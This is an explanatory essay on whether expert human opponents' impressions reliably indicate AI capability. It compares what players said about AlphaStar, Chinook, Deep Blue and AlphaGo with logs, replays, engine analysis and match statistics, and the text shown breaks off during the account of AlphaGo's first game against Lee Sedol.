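# How trustworthy are expert opponents' impressions as evidence of AI capability?

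## What can an opponent's impression tell us, and how can it be checked?

AI developers have long tested their systems against skilled people, at first chess and checkers champions and later Go professionals, poker players, video-game professionals and military pilots. Each contest produces a result and usually testimony too, because the human player tends to say how strong the machine felt, how it seemed to think and what it seemed to want. Other people then use that testimony to judge how capable the system is.

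In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by five games to none at StarCraft II, a strategy video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), MaNa said that the program had used "a very human style of gameplay I wouldn't have expected". Later that year Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, checked the replay files, which list the commands each side gave. In battle, professionals playing one another typically peaked at about 200 to 350 actions per minute, and Korzekwa found no clear case above 400 to 450. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute over five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, with perfect accuracy. MaNa may have been thinking of AlphaStar's strategies, which could have seemed human because DeepMind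 had first trained it on recorded human games. But it handled units in battle faster than any person Korzekwa could find.

MaNa was an expert opponent, meaning a highly skilled person who competes against an AI system and reports on the experience. An impression is what such a person says about the system's strength, style, workings or purpose based on competing against it, as opposed to the recorded result. Over-reading means crediting the system with more strength, understanding or purpose than it had, and under-reading means crediting it with less.

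### Strength, style, workings and intent

Opponents make four kinds of claim, and different evidence bears on each. Claims about strength are the most straightforward, because further games test them directly. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, whom AlphaStar also beat 5–0, said its strength surprised him. Even this claim needs some context, because TLO was playing Protoss, one of the game's three "races", and he specialised in a different one.

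Claims about how human a system's style is depend heavily on what the speaker expects of humans and machines. In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) had 24 chess players, mostly of club level and not experts, each play eight fast games against hidden opponents, all of whom replied after ten seconds. The players judged their opponent to be human in 34 of 48 games against a real human and in 33 of 48 against Maia, a program trained to imitate human moves. They recognised the top engine Stockfish, at full strength, as a computer in 36 of 48 games, though they may have relied on its playing strength as much as its style. Players explained some mistakes as human error and others as a computer's attempt to play badly.

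A program's moves alone cannot settle a claim about how it works. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built the backgammon program TD-Gammon, which learned by playing against itself and adjusting its predictions of who would win. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) recall in *Leveling the Playing Field* that the backgammon analyst Woolsey called it "smart" and thought it learned much as people do, unlike "dumb" chess programs that merely calculate faster. Either kind of program can make good moves, so we have to look at the design to tell which description fits.

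Intent, the aim or reason that an opponent believes lies behind an action, is even harder to check. Korzekwa, an analyst and not an opponent, wrote that AlphaStar seemed to reserve much of its limited allowance of actions for the critical moment. The replays show its commands bunching in combat, but they cannot show whether anything inside the network amounted to saving actions up. The commands might bunch there because there are more useful commands to give in a battle.

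### Before, during and after a contest

A statement made before a contest is a forecast, usually based on earlier versions of the machine or on no version at all. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. According to Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the program Chess 4.7 scored only one and a half points against him in 1978. Eleven years later Deep Thought, a much stronger machine, beat him in all four of their games. Levy's forecast was correct for the decade it covered, but it gave no information about the next one.

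Remarks made during play are useful because the speaker does not yet know the outcome. In *Marion Tinsley*, Schaeffer (1996) describes a 1990 game between his checkers program Chinook and Tinsley, who lost seven games in the last 45 years of his life. Schaeffer had just played Chinook's tenth move when Tinsley looked up and said, "You're going to regret that." Chinook was searching twenty moves ahead and evaluated the position as favorable to itself. A few moves later its evaluation fell to equality, then turned against it, and Schaeffer's side eventually resigned. Schaeffer estimated that Chinook would have needed to search sixty moves ahead to find that the tenth move lost. This is one anecdote, and people retell warnings that came true more often than those that didn't. But Tinsley made a definite claim about a single move, using only his knowledge of checkers and the position in front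 of him.

After the contest, an opponent can say much more because he has seen the whole match and perhaps the replays, but he also knows who won. MaNa and TLO gave their verdicts after losing 5–0, and a player who has lost that badly has an obvious reason to find the winner impressive.

### How little a short match settles

The result is the most obvious check on an impression of strength. The Elo rating system, which chess adopted and other games have borrowed, turns results into a scale. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by d points, the share of the points that player should score is

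p = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give p = 0.5, and a 200-point lead gives about 0.76. One can also use the formula to estimate a rating difference from a score, but a short match gives a very imprecise estimate.

In 2016, AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1. If we treat the games as independent, with no draws and the same winning chance p each time, the 95% interval for p runs from about 0.28 to about 0.995. The lower end is the value of p at which the probability of four or more wins in five games is 2.5%, so 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025. The upper end is the value at which the probability of four or fewer wins is 2.5%, so 1 − p⁵ = 0.025. For a 5–0 score, the lower end is about 0.48, found from p⁵ = 0.025. The table adds two longer matches with the same 80% score as the 4–1 match.

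| Score | 95% interval for the chance of winning a game | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4–1 | 28% to 99.5% | −160 to +920 |
| 5–0 | 48% to 100% | −15 upwards, with no upper limit |
| 20–5 | 59% to 93% | +65 to +450 |
| 80–20 | 71% to 87% | +150 to +335 |

So a machine that wins 4–1 might be far better than any human, or it might be weaker than its opponent and have been lucky. Even after MaNa's five losses, it is barely possible that he was slightly the better player. The calculation also overstates how much we can learn from the results, because it assumes that every game was against the same machine. Korzekwa notes that TLO and MaNa played 11 different versions of AlphaStar over their 11 games.

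Longer matches would help, but people seldom play them. Regan estimates that the notable human–computer chess games played under tournament conditions over 40 years number in the low hundreds, with at most a dozen for any major version of a machine. The United States Chess Federation labels a rating based on 25 or fewer games "provisional". People turn to impressions because there are so few games. A five-game match yields five results, but the opponent has watched the machine make hundreds of decisions and tried to answer each one. How much the opponent's impression adds depends on whether they would have said something different had the machine been weaker.

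### Engines, logs, builders and attacks

Engines, the programs that play or analyse a game, can go over those same decisions. A later engine can be strong enough to judge an earlier one's play. Regan cites an experiment in which a current engine on a smartphone soundly beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware fifty times faster. Analysing moves also gives more data than looking only at results. Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta, in *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, estimate that an average game offers 25 usable decisions after the analyst discards memorised openings and positions already won or lost.

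Regan uses such analysis to compute an intrinsic performance rating, which estimates a player's Elo level from the quality of the moves rather than the results. These estimates have wide margins of error. Deep Thought's rating for 1989 is 2955 ± 245 in its games against Miles, Renet and Valvo, and 2325 ± 400 in its games against the grandmaster Robert Byrne. Regan also warns that the rating really measures similarity to Rybka 3, the engine used to evaluate the moves, and that it reflects accuracy more than the problems a player sets the opponent.

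A different engine, or the same engine searching to a different depth, may well judge the same play differently. When Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the engine Crafty to rank the world chess champions, the order changed with the search depth. Regan and colleagues add that, at the search depth used for the main ranking, Crafty was clearly weaker than the champions it ranked. They recommend using a panel of engines, since any engine can be wrong.

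An engine's evaluation also doesn't directly measure how difficult a position is for a person. *Game Intelligence* (2023) points out that engine evaluations assume the engine is playing against itself. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) took 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 scores within a tenth of a pawn of equality and tracked them through millions of online games. Human results favoured one side, typically by about two percentage points, and the same pattern appeared in separate groups of players. The side that did worse also thought for longer. The effect is small, and Park leaves open whether it comes from the positions or from the players who choose them. Still, a grandmaster who reports feeling squeezed in a position that an engine scores as level may be describing a real difficulty.

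For claims about how a system works, the better check is the log, the system's own record of what it computed before each action. A log can show how far a program searched and which move it rated highest. It also contains the program's errors, so a log of Chinook's tenth move would have recorded an advantage that did not exist. Replay files record only commands, not computation, and even the commands turned out to be hard to interpret. In its second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute (180 against 270) and had a lower five-second peak (495 against 615). But Korzekwa found that MaNa reached his peak early on, by switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the fight that probably won it the game. Korzekwa had to judge which commands were useful and, not being an expert player, expects to have missed some things.

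Builders know their system best, but they also have an interest in how impressive it looks. DeepMind initially attributed AlphaStar's wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions. Five days later, it clarified that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both players. Korzekwa concluded that speed was probably the main reason for the wins, though he thought the question was harder than many of DeepMind's critics acknowledged. Companies also choose which of their opponents' remarks to publish. Schaeffer's story about Tinsley is easier to believe because it reflected badly on his own program.

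The remaining check is to attack the system. Exploitability is how much a system would lose to an opponent who knew and attacked its weaknesses, and a system that wins most of its games can still be highly exploitable. OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, won 99.4% of its competitive games during four days of public play in 2019, yet Canaan and colleagues report that one human team beat it ten times in a row. MaNa beat AlphaStar in their sixth game, in January 2019, by exploiting a blatant failure in how it managed its units. That agent was a new version with a restricted view of the map and less training than the ones that had beaten him, and Korzekwa suspects that these handicaps affected the result more than any flaw it shared with the earlier agents. A successful attack proves that the version attacked has a weakness, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it has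 none, because the result depends on who was looking and for how long.

### The terms of the contest

An impression also depends on what each side could see and do. Canaan and colleagues divide the fairness of a human–machine contest into seven dimensions:

- input, or whether both sides receive the same information;
- output, which covers the available actions and their speed and precision;
- experience, meaning time spent on the game;
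- knowledge that others have compiled, such as tables of openings;
- computing power;
- psychology, including fear and fatigue;
- common sense, where humans usually have the advantage (they know without training that dragons tend to be dangerous).

How a system receives information and carries out its moves matters little in board games. AlphaGo needed a person to place its stones, but a robot arm would not have made it better at Go. In video games, it can affect what the opponent is judging. The version of AlphaStar that beat MaNa 5–0 received data on every visible unit across the whole map, while he had to move a camera to see them. OpenAI's Dota agents had a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable to a human's, but the AI researcher Mike Cook pointed to moments when they interrupted spells in a way that seemed impossible for people. Cook also warned that excellence in one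 part of the game, such as team fights, could give an illusion of greater competence overall. An opponent who loses every fight because the machine reacts faster may easily mistake its speed for good judgement.

Preparation is often lopsided as well. AlphaStar's agents had each trained on up to 200 years of play, and MaNa met each of them once. Kasparov complained that he had no earlier games by Deep Blue to study before their match. Fatigue also affects only the human player. A tired or rattled player makes more mistakes, and it can be hard for the player to tell these from the effects of a strong opponent.

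Canaan and colleagues conclude that a match would be completely fair only if the machine were essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. Reporting the terms of a match is more practical than trying to make it completely fair. In *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, Volz and Naujoks (2020) argue that famous matches against humans yield "very limited interpretable results", and they ask researchers to state the interface, the information available, the limits on response time, the opponents and the number of trials.

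DeepMind changed the terms for its next version. In October 2019 a second announcement, also titled DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), described an agent that had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. It ranked above 99.8% of active players. TLO now said it "doesn't feel superhuman" and that playing it felt fair, though he had helped to set the limits. Another professional, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, found its strategies and style "entirely their own", which sounds like the opposite of MaNa's "very human". But Schwimer and MaNa were describing different versions, trained differently and held to different limits.

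## What did Kasparov sense in Deep Blue, and what had the machine done?

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played two six-game matches against Deep Blue, a chess computer that IBM developed from Deep Thought. He won the first, in Philadelphia in February 1996, by 4–2, and lost the second, in New York in May 1997, by 3½–2½. He wrote about both matches soon afterwards and again in a book twenty years later, and he still discusses them in interviews. IBM eventually published the machine's logs, and analysts have since checked the games with much stronger engines. We can compare what Kasparov thought was happening with what Deep Blue had computed at four points in these matches.

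### A pawn sacrifice in 1996

In the first game of their 1996 match, Deep Blue, playing White, moved a pawn to a square where Kasparov could easily capture it. The sacrifice broke up Black's pawns and opened the board around his somewhat exposed king, but Kasparov could see no forced way for White to win the pawn back. He might have played the move himself, on instinct. In an essay for TIME after the match, he wrote that he had sensed "a new kind of intelligence across the table".

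The essay also explains why. Computers judged positions mainly by counting material, and they could not tell whether a change in the pawn structure would matter in the long run. So a computer would never give up a pawn to change the structure, yet this one apparently had. Kasparov had not allowed for how far Deep Blue could search. It examined more than 100 million positions a second, and he later learned that it had calculated that it would win the pawn back six moves later, so by its calculations it was not sacrificing anything.

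This explanation comes from Kasparov, not from a published log. He wrote that the machine had calculated "every possible move", which is unlikely to be literally true because, as Regan explains, chess programs save time by skipping branches that cannot change the final choice. But the main point is plausible, and Kasparov had no reason to invent it. He correctly saw that the move was strong but was wrong about what had produced it.

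The correction helped him. In the other five games he tried to give Deep Blue nothing concrete to calculate towards, such as material to win or a king to attack. At one point he slightly changed the move order of a well-known opening so that the machine could no longer match the position to its database, and it failed to find a good plan. He won three of the five games and drew two. Five games are too few to separate the effect of his strategy from that of his being the better player, but he had formed a definite view of what the machine could not do and acted on it successfully. The essay ends with his guess that he had "a few years left", but he lost the rematch fifteen months after the first match.

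### The bug in game 1 of 1997

IBM returned with new chess chips and a machine roughly twice as fast. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked full-time on the program's chess knowledge since August 1996. Even so, most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an eyewitness report by Schaeffer, who built Chinook, and his colleague Plaat. The first game gave them no reason to change their minds. Kasparov gave up material for positional advantages, which computers were notoriously bad at judging, and by move 44 his advancing pawns were winning.

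Deep Blue, playing Black, then moved a rook to d1 on move 44 (written 44...Rd1), which lost immediately. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, told the statistician Nate Silver for his book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that a bug had caused the move. In Foo's radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014), Campbell added that Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, but switched to a completely different one at the last second.

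Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's main developer, had already told much the same story in his book, *Behind Deep Blue* (2002). Hsu wrote that the machine should have played 44...Rf5, and that the same bug had made a smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, give away a pawn in a training game. The bug came from how the program handled its time limits, and Hsu's colleague Joseph Hoane fixed it that night. It did not change the result of the game. Notes by the grandmaster John Nunn, which ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* reprints, show White winning after 44...Rf5 too, only more slowly.

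There is good evidence that the bug occurred, but much weaker evidence that it unnerved Kasparov. Nate Silver, quoted in Boyd (2015), argued that Kasparov took the odd move for "a sign of superior intelligence". Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to work out the move's logic, but he called the effect on Kasparov's later play his own theory and said he did not know whether it was true. Kasparov replied to Foo, through his aide Mig Greengard, that the idea was ridiculous and that the move had no impact on him.

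Kasparov might well prefer to deny that game 1 convinced him he was facing a superior intelligence, but most of what people wrote about the game supports him. Schaeffer and Plaat saw an exuberant Kasparov come down to meet the audience, and they thought the machine had played exactly as he expected. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich, who were in his camp, recalled in *A new era* that Deep Blue had played game 1 like the computers they were used to, "materialistic and tactical". In *Deep Thinking* (2017), Kasparov calls it "the time-wasting computer from game one". The Independent's chess columnist thought in 1997 that the fifth game was the one that really broke his spirit.

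A bug could still have misled an expert in this way, because it briefly misled another one. In the forum discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, first dismissed the story as nonsense. He suggested that 44...Rd1 might have been the best move Deep Blue could see, but another contributor pointed out that this would have required an incredibly deep search. Hyatt accepted that there had been a bug after someone quoted Hsu's book to him, but still regarded its effect on Kasparov as "idle speculation".

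Journalists have since attached the bug to the wrong game. Finley, writing for Wired in 2012, connected it with a remark by the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan about an "incredibly refined move", and TIME's *Did Deep Blue Beat Kasparov Because of a System Glitch?* suggested in 2015 that a glitch explained the move that made Kasparov suspect cheating. Both were referring to a move in game 2, but by Hsu's account, Hoane had fixed the bug before that game began.

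### 37.Be4 and the suspicion of human help

The second game did shake Kasparov. Deep Blue had White and had been slowly restricting his position. On move 36 its queen could enter Black's position at b6 and start taking pawns, and Kasparov was counting on the machine to do so. Nunn's notes give the continuation 36.Qb6 Rd8 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qxa6 e4, when White is two pawns ahead but Black's pieces become active. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns with 36.axb5 axb5 and then played 37.Be4. The bishop blocked the pawn that Black needed to advance, leaving Kasparov with no counterplay.

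Kasparov recalled in *Deep Thinking* that the bishop move, 37.Be4, "felt like the last nail in my coffin". He made his suspicions public two days later, after game 3. Asked whether a human had intervened, he mentioned Diego Maradona's illegal handball goal against England in 1986 and Maradona's remark that it was "the hand of God", Chabris reports in *Brave New Chess World*. Kasparov said that only the world's top players could have found the move. Within weeks of the match, he described the same decision differently. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he credited the machine with "a very human sense of danger" and thought the achievement could earn its builders a Nobel Prize.

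Kasparov's camp had two reasons for suspicion. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich wrote that Deep Blue had been taking three or four minutes over each move and then suddenly took fifteen. They also thought that it had changed overnight from playing like an ordinary computer to playing like a very strong positional player. They did consider innocent explanations, such as new settings or IBM having hidden the machine's abilities in game 1.

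The log gives a fairly simple account of 37.Be4. Chess programs search in rounds, each looking further ahead than the last, and report the best move found so far. Hyatt reprinted the last four rounds for this move:

| Search round | Best move | Evaluation for White, in pawns | Seconds used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Qb6 | 0.53 | 9 |
| 10 | Qb6 | 0.55 | 33 |
| 11 | Be4 (Qb6 falls to 0.32) | 0.37 | 182 |
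| 12, unfinished | Be4 | 0.37 | 199 |

For ten rounds of search, Deep Blue rated the queen move, Qb6, highest, as Kasparov expected a computer to. In the eleventh it searched deep enough to find better replies for Black. The score for Qb6 dropped by almost a quarter of a pawn, and Be4 came out ahead by a twentieth of a pawn. If the search had stopped one round earlier, Deep Blue would have played Qb6. Schaeffer and Plaat had already given this explanation in 1997: the queen move won material but gave Black compensation, and all of this was within the range of the search. When Hyatt ran Crafty on the position years later, the program made the same switch after about half a minute.

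The sense of danger Kasparov described was a drop in Deep Blue's score for the alternative move. He was partly right to suspect a grandmaster's influence, since Benjamin had spent months helping to improve the program's chess knowledge, but that work came before the game and applied to every position. Kasparov and his camp may also have been partly right that the machine had changed overnight. Benjamin has confirmed that IBM made changes between games, which the rules allowed.

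Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on 37.Be4, and Kasparov still said it was 14 minutes in 2024, but the log shows 199 seconds. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich put the long pause at move 35. The simplest explanation is that people later misremembered the longest pause as coming before the most famous move.

Kasparov's remaining objection concerns the evaluation. He told Doggers in *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue* that the machine could have won two or three pawns and that IBM had told him this was "too dangerous". He wanted to see figures showing what disadvantage, worth two and a half pawns, offset a three-pawn lead. Regan's description of chess programs suggests why nobody could point to such a disadvantage. A program combines material, mobility, king safety and other factors into a single number, and the log prints only the total. In the rounds that Hyatt reprinted,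 the total for Qb6 never exceeds 0.55.

The logs are imperfect evidence because they came from the accused party, and IBM handled the matter badly. During the match, Kasparov asked for the arbiter to seal the logs. He received the game 2 log only afterwards, and his spokesman said it lacked the information they needed. IBM was slow to publish the rest and took the machine out of use, so nobody could rerun the position on it. Benjamin, who was on IBM's side, wrote that the logs show every move as the machine's first choice just before it played it. According to Chabris, the match's appeals committee and almost all independent observers rejected the accusation.

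Later engines provide a check independent of IBM. The chess writer Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, found that the leading engines Komodo 8, Stockfish 6 and Houdini 4 all chose 36.axb5. Komodo put White 0.84 of a pawn ahead. In its analysis, 36.Qb6 also kept a strong advantage, provided that White followed it with Be4 instead of simply grabbing pawns. So the moves that looked extraordinary were good, but they were not the only way to play well.

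Readers of Silver's article reasonably objected that a 2015 engine's findings don't prove what a machine could find in 1997. Nunn noted at the time that most computers, including the commercial programs Fritz and Hiarcs, immediately took the pawns. Kasparov's idea of how computers played was therefore accurate for the computers he knew. His mistake was applying it to a much faster one that he had never seen play. He had asked for access to Deep Blue's games, but the contract covered only those from official competitions, and there weren't any.

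Kasparov withdrew his central charge in *Deep Thinking*, writing "I was wrong and owe the Deep Blue team an apology" about what had really destroyed his composure. Within five years, commercial engines on ordinary servers could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves. The engine on his laptop slightly favoured 37.Be4 in less than ten seconds and rated the queen move nearly as highly. He added that seeing one such move earlier would have completely changed his reactions. In a 2024 interview with Doggers, he called Deep Blue "as intelligent as your alarm clock" but still said that IBM had "failed to actually explain how it happened".

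In game 5, Kasparov again saw a human hand when Deep Blue pushed a pawn with 11...h5. Silver's *Komodo 8* (2015) reprints the log. The machine's top choice changed from one round of its search to the next, and in the tenth round 11...h5 overtook castling by a tenth of a pawn. Komodo also ranked 11...h5 among the best moves, at least for its first couple of minutes of analysis. In both games, Kasparov attributed a definite purpose to a move that the machine had chosen by a very small margin.

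### Resigning a drawn position

Game 2 ended after Deep Blue attacked Kasparov's queen with its rook (45.Ra6). Exchanging queens would have left him in a hopeless position. He could instead play 45...Qe3, giving up his bishop in the hope of perpetual check, a series of inescapable checks that leads to a draw by repetition. This looked hopeless to him too, and he resigned. By the next morning, chess players on the internet had found that 45...Qe3 would have drawn the game. When his assistant Yuri Dokhoian told him on the way to lunch, Kasparov stopped on the pavement with his hands on his head.

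His explanation has been consistent. A few weeks after the match he wrote that he had "trusted the machine's calculations". In *Deep Thinking* he reasoned that computers are especially good at finding long sequences of checks, and that Deep Blue had passed up simple ways to make its king safe, such as retreating it towards the corner. He concluded that chasing the king with his queen could not work. He told Doggers that against a human he would have played 45...Qe3.

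This argument was reasonable, but it depended on the draw being easy for a computer to find. Chabris noted that the drawing line contains several quiet moves, which neither give check nor force a reply. After 45...Qe3 46.Qxd6, for example, Black has to play the quiet 46...Re8. Regan explains that chess programs commonly search further along lines full of checks and captures, and stop sooner where the position seems calm. This is probably why Deep Blue missed the draw, which Schaeffer and Plaat placed slightly beyond the reach of its search. Kasparov was right that Deep Blue could calculate checks well, but he assumed it would be equally good at everything that looked similar.

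White has three main tries after 46...Re8. Hartston (1997), in *Chess*, a newspaper column from three days after the game, covered the first two:

- **47.Bf3** saves White's bishop, but Black draws with 47...Qc1+ 48.Kf2 Qd2+ 49.Kg1 Qc1+ 50.Kh2 Qf4+ and further checks.
- **47.h4** frees a square for White's king. Taking the bishop now loses for Black, because of 48.Ra7+ and 49.Qd7. But 47...h5 saves the game, because it prepares a check from g4 at the end of a long variation.
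- **47.Qd7+** Re7 48.Qc6 Qxe4 49.d6 Qd3+ 50.Kg1 Re8 51.Ra1 was the basis of a claim in 2007 that White escapes the checks and keeps attacking. Black's best answer is again a quiet pawn move, 51...h5.

For a while Wikipedia repeated the 2007 claim, along with the conclusion that Deep Blue had made no apparent mistake. In *Deep Blue Game 2*, a forum user called induktio tested the claim by running Crafty for about 33 hours on the position after 49.d6. Crafty still scored White 1.21 pawns ahead, but material was level and induktio could find no win. Hyatt replied that the final position was a draw, and that he and several grandmasters had spent a great many computer hours on it on the night of the game. The argument continued after Kasparov's book appeared. In *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, a thread where Leto copied out Kasparov's account, one contributor listed further drawing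 lines after 51...h5, and another told him that the draw was only in his head.

The position is very probably a draw, though nobody has proved it by exhaustive search. The complete endgame tables that Regan describes cover positions with up to seven pieces, and this one has twenty. Some of the evidence for a draw came from IBM itself, which had nothing to gain by announcing that its machine had missed a win. During game 3, C. J. Tan of the Deep Blue team told the audience that they had given the machine 45...Qe3 and that, after several minutes, it had evaluated the position as a draw.

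Kasparov lost half a point because he believed in the machine. With that half point, the match would have finished 3–3 if everything else had gone the same way. But he wrote that shame over the resignation made it nearly impossible for him to play, so the later games would probably have gone differently.

### Which of them was stronger?

Kasparov described a machine that at times "played like God". Regan's intrinsic performance ratings, which are based on moves rather than results, suggest less remarkable play. The ± figures are two standard errors. The last column treats the two players' errors as independent, so it combines their margins by taking the square root of the sum of the squares.

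| Match | Result | Deep Blue | Kasparov | Deep Blue's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Kasparov won 4–2 | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 | 305 ± 309 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue won 3½–2½ | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 | 265 ± 322 |

Neither lead is quite large enough to rule out equality. A bigger problem is that Deep Blue has the higher rating in the match it lost. Its lead of 305 Elo points predicts a score of about 85%, or five points out of six, but it scored two. Some of this difference may be bad luck over six games. Another likely reason is that a rating based on similarity to an engine may favour a machine. Kasparov was also avoiding normal play to confuse his opponent, which may have lowered his rating without making his moves less effective.

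The ratings also don't show the improvement in Deep Blue that struck everyone in 1997. Its rating fell by 65 points, although the margins of error are far too wide for the drop to be meaningful. Kasparov's official rating before the rematch was 2820, so his figure of 2585 for the rematch fits his later judgment of his own play. In *We don't need to lose out to machines* (O'Neill, 2017), he said that he had played "embarrassingly below my level" and that Deep Blue had not played as well as everyone believed. But his figure for 1996, when he won comfortably, is almost as low.

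Kasparov maintains that he was the better player in 1997, and many people who followed the match agreed. According to an interview published by the University of Alberta (1997) a few weeks after the match, he had most of the winning chances. Albert Silver also judged him superior overall, though no longer by a wide margin. This view rests largely on games 3, 4 and 5, which Kasparov drew after pressing for a win.

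Engine analysis confirms that Kasparov had chances, but the grandmasters seem to have counted some that weren't there. In game 3 the general opinion was that Kasparov stood clearly better, and Nunn gave him a slight edge, but *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) reports that the Komodo engine scored the position as level. In game 4 Nunn was convinced, even after checking with the software of 1998, that Kasparov had missed a win with 51...d4. Komodo found that 52.Rh6 holds the draw, and Deep Blue's log shows that the machine had found the same defence during the game. In game 5 Kasparov did miss a win. Komodo found 44.Rg7+, which leads to a winning ending in every line Silver examined.

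A third match might have settled the question. Keene reported in *Blue funk* (October 1997) that Kasparov had asked for one, but IBM refused and retired the machine. The nearest substitutes were Kasparov's 2003 matches against the programs Deep Junior and Fritz X3D, which he drew 3–3 and 2–2. He considers both programs at least as good as Deep Blue. If he is right and was still playing at about his 1997 level, he and Deep Blue were probably close to equal.

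## What did Go professionals say about AlphaGo, and did their verdicts hold up?

Unlike Kasparov in 1997, the Go professionals who assessed DeepMind's program AlphaGo in early 2016 had some of its games to study, but only five, all played by an older version. AlphaGo had improved for another five months by the time it played the South Korean champion Lee Sedol that March, and most of the professionals' forecasts were wrong.

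In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Professionals hold ranks from 1-dan to 9-dan. Fan Hui, the European champion who lost to AlphaGo in October 2015, was a 2-dan. Lee was a 9-dan with 18 international titles.

### The games against Fan Hui

AlphaGo beat Fan 5–0 in their formal games but only 3–2 in five faster, informal games, according to a University of Alberta course page. In Scientific American's January 2016 interviews, *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Fan called the program "very strong and stable", compared it to a wall, and said he might have taken it for a person. Toby Manning, who refereed the games, found its style unusually calm and thought a human might have started more fights.

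Google DeepMind (2016) collected more opinions in its press notes for the match against Lee. Kang Dongyoon, a 9-dan who had gone through the games, said that AlphaGo played really well but made huge mistakes in joseki, the standard corner sequences. He couldn't understand how a computer could make such mistakes. Even so, he disagreed with people who thought Lee would earn a million dollars for nothing, and said that in Lee's place he would have been afraid.

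A professional who gets a joseki (a standard corner sequence) wrong is probably weak elsewhere too, but the same inference is risky with a program. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a later version, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself. It mastered ladders, a capturing sequence that beginners learn almost at once, only late in its training. It also came to prefer corner sequences that no professional had known. Kang may therefore have seen a mix of real mistakes and moves that were only unfamiliar.

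### Forecasts about an older version

Lee Sedol expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. Youkyung Lee's Associated Press story, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*, first reported that he placed the program "a few levels lower" than himself. The agency later corrected a translator's mistake, changing the story to say that he had called AlphaGo's skill slightly lower than his own. He said AlphaGo had not had enough time to improve, and that in a year or two the result would be hard to guess.

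So he expected AlphaGo to improve, but he was wrong about how fast. Silver and colleagues write that, since October, DeepMind had made the neural networks larger and trained them for longer. It had also begun training the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position, on fast games that AlphaGo played against itself, and had repeated this process several times.

The professionals may have judged the October version quite well. They gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10% chance of winning each game against Lee, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, an interview with AlphaGo team member Chris Maddison. Even with a 10% chance in each game, the program that played in Seoul would have had only about a 1 in 2,200 chance of scoring 4–1 or better.

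The professionals' estimate of a 5 to 10% chance implies that the October version of AlphaGo was 380 to 510 Elo points weaker than Lee. Silver and colleagues rate that version at 3,144 and the Seoul version at 3,739, a gain of 595 points. That gain would put the Seoul version 85 to 215 points above Lee. At that strength it would be expected to win 62 to 77% of its games, or three to four out of five, and it won four.

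That agreement is partly circular, because Silver and colleagues used the results of both human matches to set their rating scale. They did so because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo are unrealistically high. But the calculation shows that a sound judgement of the October games could lead to a very bad forecast for March.

Some people noticed the problem at the time. Yoo Changhyuk, head coach of the Korean national team, said that Lee Sedol would win easily if AlphaGo was still at about the level it had shown against Fan Hui, but that nobody outside knew how far it had progressed. Lee Changho, another 9-dan, reasoned that DeepMind would not have issued the challenge unless it thought it had a chance, though he still expected Lee Sedol to win. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, made one of the best forecasts. She put each side's chances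 at 50% after hearing more about the program, so she relied partly on information that was not in the games.

AlphaGo's builders were unsure too. A prepared question in DeepMind's press notes mentions that the company expected a 50:50 match, and Google wrote in a post after the match that the result had surprised everyone, including Google itself. Maddison said internal tests had given the team some confidence, but the team had no way to calibrate the new version against a player of Lee's strength.

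On the eve of the match, Lee heard DeepMind explain how AlphaGo worked. He then told reporters that it might have acquired human intuition to some extent and that he no longer expected a clean sweep, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*. Yoon reported in *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m* that Lee thought he might lose a game if he made "a human mistake". Lee was right to become less confident, and he had a decent reason, since one of AlphaGo's networks had learned to imitate human experts. But he still thought he would probably lose no more than one game.

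### Game 1: a close game, except in AlphaGo's estimate

The version of AlphaGo that played in Seoul fought from the start. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan who commentated in English, noticed that it was more aggressive than it had been against Fan, so Manning's description of AlphaGo as calm was also out of date.

Chouard (2016) watched the game with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and described it in *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*. About three hours in, Hassabis and his colleagues were smiling, because the technical team could see AlphaGo's estimate of its chances. The public commentators couldn't see it and remained unsure who was ahead. Redmond was still calling the game "very close" shortly before Lee resigned.

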